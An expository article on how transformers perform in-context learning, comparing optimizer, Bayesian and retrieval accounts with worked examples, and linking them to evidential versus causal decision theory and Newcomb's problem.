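# In-context learning as optimization, Bayesian inference or retrieval, and what each implies about how a model makes decisions

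## In-context learning, and two ways to value an action

In-context learning is when a trained neural network improves at a task by using material in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. It became widely known with large language models around 2020, and researchers still disagree about how to explain it. Philosophers have an older, related disagreement, conducted in a different vocabulary, about how a rational agent should value its options when its own choice carries information about the world.

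### How a transformer predicts text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", to take an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

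P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A model that can predict the next token from the earlier ones can score or generate any text. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that the tokens that came next get a higher probability. They use gradient descent, which calculates how the error changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and human ratings.

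Nearly all current language models are transformers. A forward pass is one run through the network that turns the prompt's tokens into a probability for every possible next token, without changing any weights. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. Current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at each position is a running sum of everything computed there so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and likened it to a communication channel, since later layers can use whatever earlier layers left in it.

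Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas for both. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Every head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like a label to match against it, and a value like the content filed under that label. At position i, the head compares its query with the keys at all positions up to i and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

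aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), and output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax is the standard function that turns scores into proportions. The model multiplies the output by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, this is how the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features when "baseball" appears earlier in the sentence.

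The feedforward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. On one reading, the block acts as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present. After the top layer, a final matrix and another softmax turn the last position's vector into next-token probabilities. An example early in a prompt can therefore affect a prediction at the end only through attention.

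### Learning with the weights fixed

Consider this prompt, from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*:

hello->bonjour thank you->merci goodbye->

After two worked examples, a capable model continues with the French for "goodbye", even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate and the model's weights don't change.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the phenomenon famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They compared prompts that contained only an instruction (zero-shot), an instruction and one example (one-shot), or typically 10 to 100 examples (few-shot). Accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gain from examples also tended to grow with the size of the model. In a footnote, they declined to say whether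 the model learns a new task from scratch from the examples or recognizes a pattern from training. The French prompt shows why this is hard to settle. GPT-3's training text contained plenty of French, so the two examples may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that in-context learning should include any case where earlier context lowers the error of later predictions, such as following an instruction or working out what a pronoun refers to. They point out that most of the theory concerns the narrower few-shot case. The evidence is also limited because much of it comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

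Three accounts of the mechanism dominate the literature.

According to the optimizer account, training produces a learned optimizer, a procedure that improves a solution step by step during the forward pass. In the best-studied version of this account, the attention layers perform gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

On the Bayesian account, the context is evidence about a latent task θ, the hidden variable that determines which rule or source generated the sequence. The model's forecast is the posterior predictive, which is the average of each task's forecast, weighted by that task's probability given the context.

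On the retrieval account, the model copies from the context, or it uses the examples to identify a task already stored in its weights and then performs that task. It copies mainly through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

### Function, algorithm, circuit

The optimization, Bayesian and retrieval accounts of in-context learning sometimes conflict, but they are often answers to different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires understanding the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to language models. For in-context learning, the three questions are which function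 from context to prediction the model computes, which algorithm it uses to compute that function, and which circuit of attention heads and feedforward blocks runs the algorithm.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from urns with unknown proportions. Suppose there are m colors and every mix of proportions is equally likely before the first draw. After n draws, r of them red, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the next ball is red at (r + 1)/(n + m). With three colors and five reds in seven draws, that is 6/10. A network could reach this number by tracking a probability for each possible urn and revising all of them after every draw. It could also count the reds, add one, and divide by n + m. Both procedures give the same outputs, so no test of outputs alone could tell them apart. A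 network that uses the counting algorithm can still be called Bayesian, because that term describes the function it computes.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They compared the networks' predictions with those of four Bayesian predictors, then disabled internal connections one at a time to see which ones mattered. With many chains in the training set, the network learned to use an induction head to predict from a tally of what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. With few chains, it identified which training chain had generated the sequence, using a different circuit that pools the context into a summary vector, which steers the later layers. They also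 showed that under some architectures the pooling circuit can produce the tally-based predictions, so knowing which function a network computes is not enough to identify the circuit that computes it.

Two accounts conflict only if they answer the same question differently. A claim about the algorithm can still conflict with a claim about the function, because the algorithm determines which function the network computes. For example, a network that takes exactly one gradient step will, on some prompts, give a different forecast from one that averages over all tasks exactly, so both claims can't be true of the same network. Other pairs of accounts are compatible. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) presents its theory, in which each layer narrows down the latent task a little further, as a step toward joining the Bayesian and gradient-descent pictures.

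Readers can also mistake a result about which function a model computes for one about the algorithm it uses. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer block given a context produces the same output as the block without that context but with a small, exactly specified change to its feedforward weights. Token by token, these changes take the form of gradient descent steps. The theorem alone is not evidence that the model runs an optimizer, because the hardware never computes the weight change, as they stress, and any series of additive updates can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss.

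The function a network computes can also be more or less Bayesian. It may match Bayes' rule closely on urn problems but only loosely on questions in English. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the two answers systematically failed to add up to one. Ku and colleagues report this result but still recommend Bayesian models as a benchmark, because a system's departures from the ideal give clues about its algorithm.

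### Conditioning and intervening

Decision theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its aims as utilities U(o) over possible outcomes o. The agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, but decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating it.

Conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence about everything correlated with it, which gives P(o | a). Intervening means setting the action from outside, so that it is evidence only about its effects, which gives P(o | do(a)). *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a formal definition in which an intervention replaces whatever normally determines the action and leaves everything causally upstream of the action unchanged.

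The two come apart when there is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the action and its outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes its example from the tobacco industry, which suggested in the 1950s that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. If that had been true, learning that someone smokes would have raised the probability that they get cancer, while making them smoke would have done them no harm. Write z for the confounder, and suppose it is the only one. Then

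P(o | a) = Σ_z P(o | a, z) P(z | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_z P(o | a, z) P(z)

The formulas differ only in the probability of the hidden variable, which conditioning updates based on the action and intervening leaves unchanged. Without a confounder the two formulas agree, so the difference doesn't matter in most everyday decisions. A record of what people did and what happened to them is enough to estimate P(o | a). The direct way to estimate P(o | do(a)) is to run an experiment in which someone outside the system assigns the actions at random.

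Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by conditioning on it:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the action as an intervention:

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o)

Suppose smoking is worth 1 unit of utility and cancer is worth −10. The agent believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that 80% of smokers get cancer, compared with 20% of everyone else. EDT then values smoking at 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining at −2. CDT values smoking 1 unit higher than abstaining, because smoking doesn't change whether the agent has the gene and so doesn't change the risk of cancer.

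### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and left it empty otherwise.

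| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Under CDT, the choice cannot change what is already in the box. Let p be the probability that the box is full, whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. The confounder is the agent's predisposition, which affects both the prediction and the choice. With these payoffs, EDT favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

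Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that nearly everybody who took one box left a millionaire. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but their tickets didn't make them rich. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever was inside. EDT even recommends paying a large sum, £100,000 in the textbook's version, to stop the predictor from revealing the contents. This is because an agent who could see them would take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

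Next-token training fits conditional probabilities to text people wrote, which often omits the reasons for their choices. When a language model acts by writing down a choice, that choice joins the context in the same form as everything else. Its effect on the model's next forecast may depend on how in-context learning works. If the model infers a latent task θ, its own action could serve as evidence about θ, which would play the role of the gene or the predisposition. It is less clear how the same tokens would affect a learned optimizer or a retrieved routine. The question has some practical importance because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, other agents can copy or inspect a model's weights, so AI systems may face Newcomb-like situations far more often than people do.

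## The optimizer account: gradient descent inside the forward pass

The optimizer account grew out of a toy problem, linear regression. A prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) in which every y equals w*·x for some hidden vector w*. It then gives a new input x_q, and the network has to predict w*·x_q. The least-squares formula already solves this problem exactly, without a transformer. The problem is useful because its standard algorithms are well understood and approach the answer at different speeds, so researchers can check which one a network's predictions resemble.

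Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on problems of this kind. Each x had 20 entries, and every training prompt used a new w*. The trained network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples, when there are as many examples as unknowns.

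Memorizing the training vectors can't explain this. The network was trained on 32 million hidden vectors, and answering with the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2. Another network, trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, did about as well, even though the best of its vectors would have given an error of about 0.5. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers to fit small decision trees from 100 examples, and these transformers outperformed standard tree-fitting algorithms on the same data. So a forward pass has enough capacity for a fairly strong learning procedure. These experiments measured only the networks' predictions, so they don't show how the networks compute them.

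### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights that make a single linear attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Linear attention is standard attention without the softmax.

Write the squared error on the examples as

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

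Its gradient is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 this is −Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so a step of size η against the gradient gives

w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for the new input is

w₁·x_q = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

Linear attention at the final position outputs Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ. If the query q is x_q, each key kᵢ is xᵢ and each value vᵢ is ηyᵢ, the two expressions are identical.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit the rule y = 2x. With η = 0.1, one step from w = 0 gives w₁ = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0. A second step has to start from w₁, but the network never stores w, so the construction changes the examples instead. While the first layer computes its prediction for x_q, it also subtracts from each yᵢ the value that w₁ predicts for xᵢ, which turns the examples into (1, 1) and (2, 2). A step from zero on these new examples adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5 to w, the same amount that a second step on the original examples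 would have added.

| Layers so far | Left to explain at x = 1 | Left to explain at x = 2 | Implied w | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining distance to 2. With a step size of η = 0.2, a single step would reach 2, and with any step size above 0.4, each step would overshoot by more than the last.

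*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) presented a different construction at about the same time. It needs several layers, including feedforward blocks, to carry out one step of gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether training would find those weights.

A construction shows that weights exist with which a transformer implements gradient descent. It doesn't show that a network trained on toy regression problems learns such weights. Most readers care about a still stronger claim, that language models trained on ordinary text implement gradient descent when someone gives them examples.

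### What training finds

The evidence is good for the toy problem. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten-entry inputs, then compared it with one gradient step at the best step size they could find. Over 10,000 new problems, the layer and the gradient step gave nearly the same predictions, which responded in nearly the same way to changes in x_q. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights were close enough to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked equally well.

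Gradient descent with a fixed step size can also fail when inputs are too large, which gives researchers something to test for. If the inputs in the worked example doubled, to (2, 4) and (4, 8), steps of 0.1 would move w from 0 to 4, back to 0, and so on, never settling at 2. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained layer larger inputs than those used in training, its error rose just as gradient descent's did. A layer that had learned a more robust way to solve regression would not have failed like this.

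Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Their behavior matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which multiplies every input by (I − γXXᵀ) between steps, where X is the matrix of inputs. This shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most, so one step size suits all directions better. GD++ with only a step size and a γ tuned for each layer reproduced the trained five-layer network almost perfectly.

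The setup favored the hypothesis because each token held an x and its y together, whereas in an ordinary prompt they come one after the other. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also trained a two-layer network with x and y in separate tokens. Its first layer learned to merge each x with the neighboring y, and the second took a single gradient step. This only worked with a softmax in the first layer. Networks with softmax throughout still matched gradient descent, but less closely. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

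Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved part of this. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step, which amounts to a separate step size for each direction. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance λᵢ in direction i, and the hidden vector is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Then the best possible single layer of linear attention takes one such step on the average error over the n examples, with step sizes

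ηᵢ = 1 / [ λᵢ (n + 1)/n + (Σₖ λₖ)/n ]

With two directions of variance 4 and 1, this gives steps of 0.24 and 0.94 when there are 100 examples, and 0.17 and 0.45 when there are five. The steps are smaller in the direction where the inputs vary more, and smaller in both directions when there are fewer examples. Training stores these step sizes in the weights, and the layer can't compute them from the prompt, so they suit the distribution of problems rather than the particular problem in the prompt.

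The one-layer result describes the best weights, and Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues soon afterwards proved that training reaches them. The proofs for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues showed that certain weights that implement preconditioned steps are critical points, where the training gradient is zero, so training could stop there but could also stop elsewhere. In their experiments, three-layer networks ended up with this structure.

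Even in this simple setting, the best procedure differs slightly from textbook gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) works out the best weights for a network that applies the same layer twice to problems with two-entry inputs. The optimal layer only rescales the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

### Gradient descent or something faster

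Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that the networks run a different optimizer, Iterative Newton. This is a second-order method, which means it uses the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope.

In the worked example the exact answer is Σxy / Σx² = 10/5. Iterative Newton approximates the division by improving an estimate M of 1/5, using only multiplication and subtraction:

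M ← 2M − 5M²

Starting from M = 0.1, it gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying by 10 turns these into values of w:

| Updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the relative error, while each step of Newton's method squares it. The difference in speed becomes very large when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because gradient descent must then take tiny steps.

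Fu and colleagues read out a prediction after every layer of a trained GPT-2-style transformer and compared the sequence with the steps of gradient descent and Newton's method. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. Like Newton's method and unlike gradient descent, the network handled badly scaled inputs about as easily as well-scaled ones. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k layers plus a fixed number of extra ones. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the existence proofs from linear regression to logistic regression, which predicts categories.

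The reply is that the term "gradient descent" covers more than the plain algorithm. Fu and colleagues themselves note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant that reaches Newton-like speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. GD++ already corrects for curvature. So Fu and colleagues' evidence counts heavily against the claim that each layer performs one plain gradient step, but much less against the broader claim that the layers improve a solution step by step. Their evidence also concerns the model's predictions rather than its internal computation. They had to train a new readout to get predictions from a middle layer, and a close match between two sequences of predictions doesn't prove that the network computes an inverse anywhere.

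Whether a model behaves like gradient descent may also depend on its size. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues found such behavior only in small models. Larger models came close to the exact least-squares answer, which is also the Bayesian answer here.

### Temporal-difference learning in the forward pass

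In linear regression, every example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets rewards instead and has to work out how good each state is. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward under a fixed way of acting, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard method for estimating values from experience.

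Describe each state s by a list of features φ(s) and estimate its value as w·φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward R, TD learning computes an error and corrects w:

δ = R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)

w ← w + α δ φ(s)

The error δ compares the old estimate for s with a better-informed one, which adds the reward received to the discounted estimate for the next state. The TD update isn't gradient descent, because the target R + γ w·φ(s′) depends on w and the update ignores that dependence. TD learning therefore tests whether the optimizer account extends beyond gradient descent.

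Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a construction for linear attention. The prompt has one token per observed move, which holds φ(s), γφ(s′) and R. A last token holds the features of the state whose value the network should estimate. Each layer makes one TD update averaged over all n moves:

w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼ φ(sⱼ)

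As in regression, w never appears explicitly. The slot that starts with the reward R holds the current error δ after each layer, just as the yᵢ turned into leftovers above. For the state being evaluated, the corresponding slot accumulates the negative of the value estimate, and the output flips the sign.

Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, give each state its own feature, and choose α so that each update corrects the full error. Both estimates start at 0. The errors are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the first layer raises the estimate for B to 1. That changes the error for A to 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the second layer raises the estimate for A to 0.9. Both errors are now zero and both estimates are correct, even though the prompt didn't include the value of A. Information about the reward moved back one state per layer, so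 a longer chain would need more layers.

Wang and colleagues then trained a network that applies one attention layer three times. They used 4,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states each, and 30 moves in each prompt. They trained the network with TD learning, adjusting the weights only to improve the value estimates and leaving every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the weights ended up close to the construction, apart from an overall scale. But TD learning did not appear in the forward pass when the features or the transition probabilities stayed the same across tasks.

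They proved less than they observed. The construction is exact for any number of layers, but their result about training covers only a single layer and makes symmetry assumptions about the features. They proved that once the weights are in a certain family, which includes weights that implement TD learning, training keeps them there. They did not prove that training brings the weights into that family. They also gave weights that implement several related algorithms, but did not show that training finds any of those weights.

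Networks with softmax attention produced value estimates similar to those of TD learning, but the way their estimates changed with the features matched TD learning less closely. In all of these experiments the network evaluated a fixed policy and never picked an action, so the experiments don't show what a value learner of this kind would choose.

### Context as a change to the weights

The constructions so far need special weights. The theorem of Dherin and colleagues, which trades a context for a change to the feedforward weights, needs almost nothing. The derivation is short. Let a be what the attention block outputs at the final position without the context, and a + c what it outputs with the context. The feedforward block begins by multiplying this by a matrix W. To get the same result from a alone, we need a change ΔW such that

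(W + ΔW) a = W(a + c)

and the smallest one that works is

ΔW = (Wc) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For instance, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). With the context, the block computes W(a + c) = W(1, 1) = (3, 7). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), and W + ΔW also maps a to (3, 7). ΔW has rank one because every row is a multiple of (1, 0), so it changes the output only for the part of an input that lies along that direction. In a block with the usual residual connection, a bias vector must also change.

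Rewriting the effect of a prompt as weight changes is not by itself evidence of an optimizer, since it can be done even for a network with random weights or a prompt that contains no task. In ordinary optimization, the steps reduce an objective that someone could write down beforehand. Here, the loss that turns the weight changes into gradient steps is different for every token. It is also linear in the weights, so unless it is constant, it has no minimum for the steps to approach.

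The theorem also covers recurrent networks, an older architecture that is worse at in-context learning. When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implied weight changes kept fluctuating as the prompt grew, whereas with attention they shrank towards zero. Because the theorem holds for both architectures, it can't explain why attention is better at in-context learning.

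The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained on linear regression, fine-tuned its feedforward weights on the examples from a prompt, one at a time, and compared the resulting weight changes with those the theorem implies. The two sets of changes pointed in similar directions and reduced the error on new inputs at a similar rate. This is evidence that the implied changes help with the regression task, but the network was trained for regression, so the finding belongs with the toy results above.

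Another difference from fine-tuning is that ΔW depends on a, so each new question implies a different change, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions. In a one-layer network, Dherin and colleagues approximated the many changes with a single fixed one, fitted on up to 100 questions. The approximation also worked on held-out questions, and it improved as they fitted it on more questions.

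### The case of language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-style models examples from six text-classification datasets, once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data. They measured whether the two treatments changed the models' attention outputs and attention patterns in similar ways, and concluded that in-context learning in real language models works as a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

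Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison and found problems with it. The similarity score for attention outputs rescaled the vectors before subtracting them, which makes unrelated changes look alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two random changes of a suitable size score 0.25, above fine-tuning's average of 0.187. Without the rescaling, fine-tuning's average fell to about 0.10.

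They also ran the test on models with random weights, which can't do in-context learning. On attention outputs, the random models scored at least as well as the trained model on four of five datasets. But on a corrected score for attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on three datasets and about the same on the other two.

Deutch and colleagues then pointed out that a layer's computation in a forward pass depends only on the layers below it, while the update to its weights in fine-tuning depends on the gradient from the layers above. They built a version of gradient descent without this dependence on higher layers, in which each layer predicts the next token directly and is updated separately. This raised the average score for attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and the corrected score for attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34. The change makes the hypothesis more plausible, but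 both scores are still too low to show a good fit.

Shen and colleagues argued that in-context learning can't be ordinary gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent sums the gradients of all examples before taking a step, so their order doesn't matter. Language models, however, are known to be sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt.

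One reply is that some versions of gradient descent do depend on order. If the second example above were (2, 5), no line through the origin would fit both points, and taking one step per example would give w = 1.12 starting with (1, 2) but 1.10 starting with (2, 5). Akyürek and colleagues' construction also processes examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply. When they gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably more than those of copies fine-tuned with one-at-a-time methods.

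The comparison still ignores that each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, so an early example can't benefit from a later one. With that restriction, the two-layer construction gives w = 1.90 for the same two points in one order and 1.88 in the other. An optimizer inside a language model would therefore depend on the order of its examples even if it were designed to ignore it. The effect in this example would have to be much larger to explain how much order matters in real models. Order sensitivity rules out exact batch gradient descent, but it is only suggestive evidence against algorithms that loosely resemble it.

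Shen and colleagues also object that von Oswald and colleagues' construction, scaled up to LLaMA, would require key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while the real matrices are far denser. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and many dense matrices have a sparse product. It is harder to explain how a model would set its step size, since the right one depends on how many examples the prompt contains.

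They also compared LLaMA-7B's outputs on four datasets when it was given up to eight examples in the prompt and when it was fine-tuned on the same examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. But the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, and a forward pass can perform far fewer steps, so the final predictions were likely to differ whichever account is right.

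As Deutch and colleagues observe, "gradient descent" means something different in these experiments than in the toy results. Dai and colleagues hypothesize that the prompt acts like fine-tuning of the language model itself. In the regression experiments, gradient descent improves a small linear model that exists only implicitly, in the activations. The low similarity scores count against the fine-tuning hypothesis but provide little evidence about whether a small implicit model exists. Shen and colleagues tried to test for one by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer. They again found a gap, but they could not search all possible subsets of weights. An implicit model also need not be in any subset of the weights, just as w is in none of the matrices in the worked example.

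So the optimizer account is close to established for small networks trained on regression, but it remains a hypothesis for language models. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that language models may differ partly because they recognize the task from the examples in the prompt and then use what they already know about it. LLaMA-7B classified 42% of news items correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, about the same accuracy as it achieved with a handful of examples in the prompt.

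## The Bayesian account: a posterior over hidden tasks

The Bayesian account can explain why a handful of examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt did as much as 512 examples in fine-tuning. If a model already gives news classification a reasonable prior probability, a few examples can raise that probability close to one. On this account, a network trained only to predict text would behave this way because Bayesian forecasts minimize the training loss.

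### Why training favors Bayesian forecasts

Suppose a random process produces each training sequence in two steps. It picks a latent task θ with probability p(θ), then generates tokens from that task. The network sees the tokens but never θ. Averaged over tasks, a sequence x has probability

P(x) = Σ_θ p(θ) P(x | θ)

Training minimizes the log-loss, which is −log Q(x) if the network gives the sequence probability Q(x). The expected log-loss splits into two parts:

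−Σ_x P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The first part doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q, which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The best possible network therefore reproduces P, and its forecast for the next token is

P(next | context) = Σ_θ P(next | θ, context) p(θ | context)

with p(θ | context) proportional to p(θ) P(context | θ), by Bayes' rule. This is the posterior predictive. For a continuous range of tasks the sum becomes an integral, ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | context) dθ if the tokens are independent once θ is fixed. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave this argument for networks with a memory, a year before GPT-3.

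Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. The first coin produces heads, heads, tails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. After those three flips, the probability that it is the first coin is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.096) = 0.57, and the probability that the next flip lands heads is 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.63.

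A network can arrive at 0.63 without any of this arithmetic. Among 10,000 training sequences, about 640 from the first coin and 480 from the second begin with heads, heads, tails. Heads comes next in about 512 of the 640 and 192 of the 480, which is 704 out of 1,120, or 63%. So a network that learns how often heads follows those three flips gives the Bayesian forecast. Learning a frequency for each sequence can't work for long contexts, where the network needs a computation that generalizes, because a particular sequence of 100 flips almost never occurs twice.

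The same formula shows why learning in context can be fast. P(x) is at least p(θ) P(x | θ), so the ideal network's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor given θ by at most log 1/p(θ). With two equally likely coins, the extra loss is at most one bit, however long the sequence is. For a task with a prior probability of one in a million, it is at most about 20 bits.

This argument describes the best possible network. A real network comes close only if it can represent the ideal forecasts and if training, on enough data, succeeds in producing them. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats it as an open question whether networks approach the Bayesian solution or mostly operate in a regime that Bayesian theory describes poorly. The context also has to resemble those in training, because the loss barely penalizes bad forecasts in contexts that almost never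 come up. The argument covers only training on prediction. Further training on human ratings optimizes something else.

### Networks with a known prior

Researchers who generate the training data know the prior and can calculate the ideal forecasts exactly. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads one input at a time and carries a memory forward, on sequences of ten coin flips, with every coin bias equally likely. By the urn formula, the ideal forecast for heads is then (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so heads then tails should leave the network in a state equivalent to the one after tails then heads. When the researchers plotted the network's memory along its two main directions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

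*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Over 20 steps, the recurrent networks' forecasts were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and in the bandit tasks they earned essentially the same rewards as the Bayes-optimal agent. Matching that agent is hard because it sometimes gives up immediate reward to learn which machine is better.

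Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether transformers can also infer what kind of rule generated a sequence. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of a function on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the time the function adds a fixed number, wrapping around after 15, and half the time it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. Any single pair fits some shift, so one pair can't distinguish the two kinds. If the function is a shift, the first pair determines the second output, while an arbitrary mapping would produce that output one time in 15. Two pairs that fit a shift therefore favor it by 15 to 1, and three pairs by 15 × 14 = 210 to 1.

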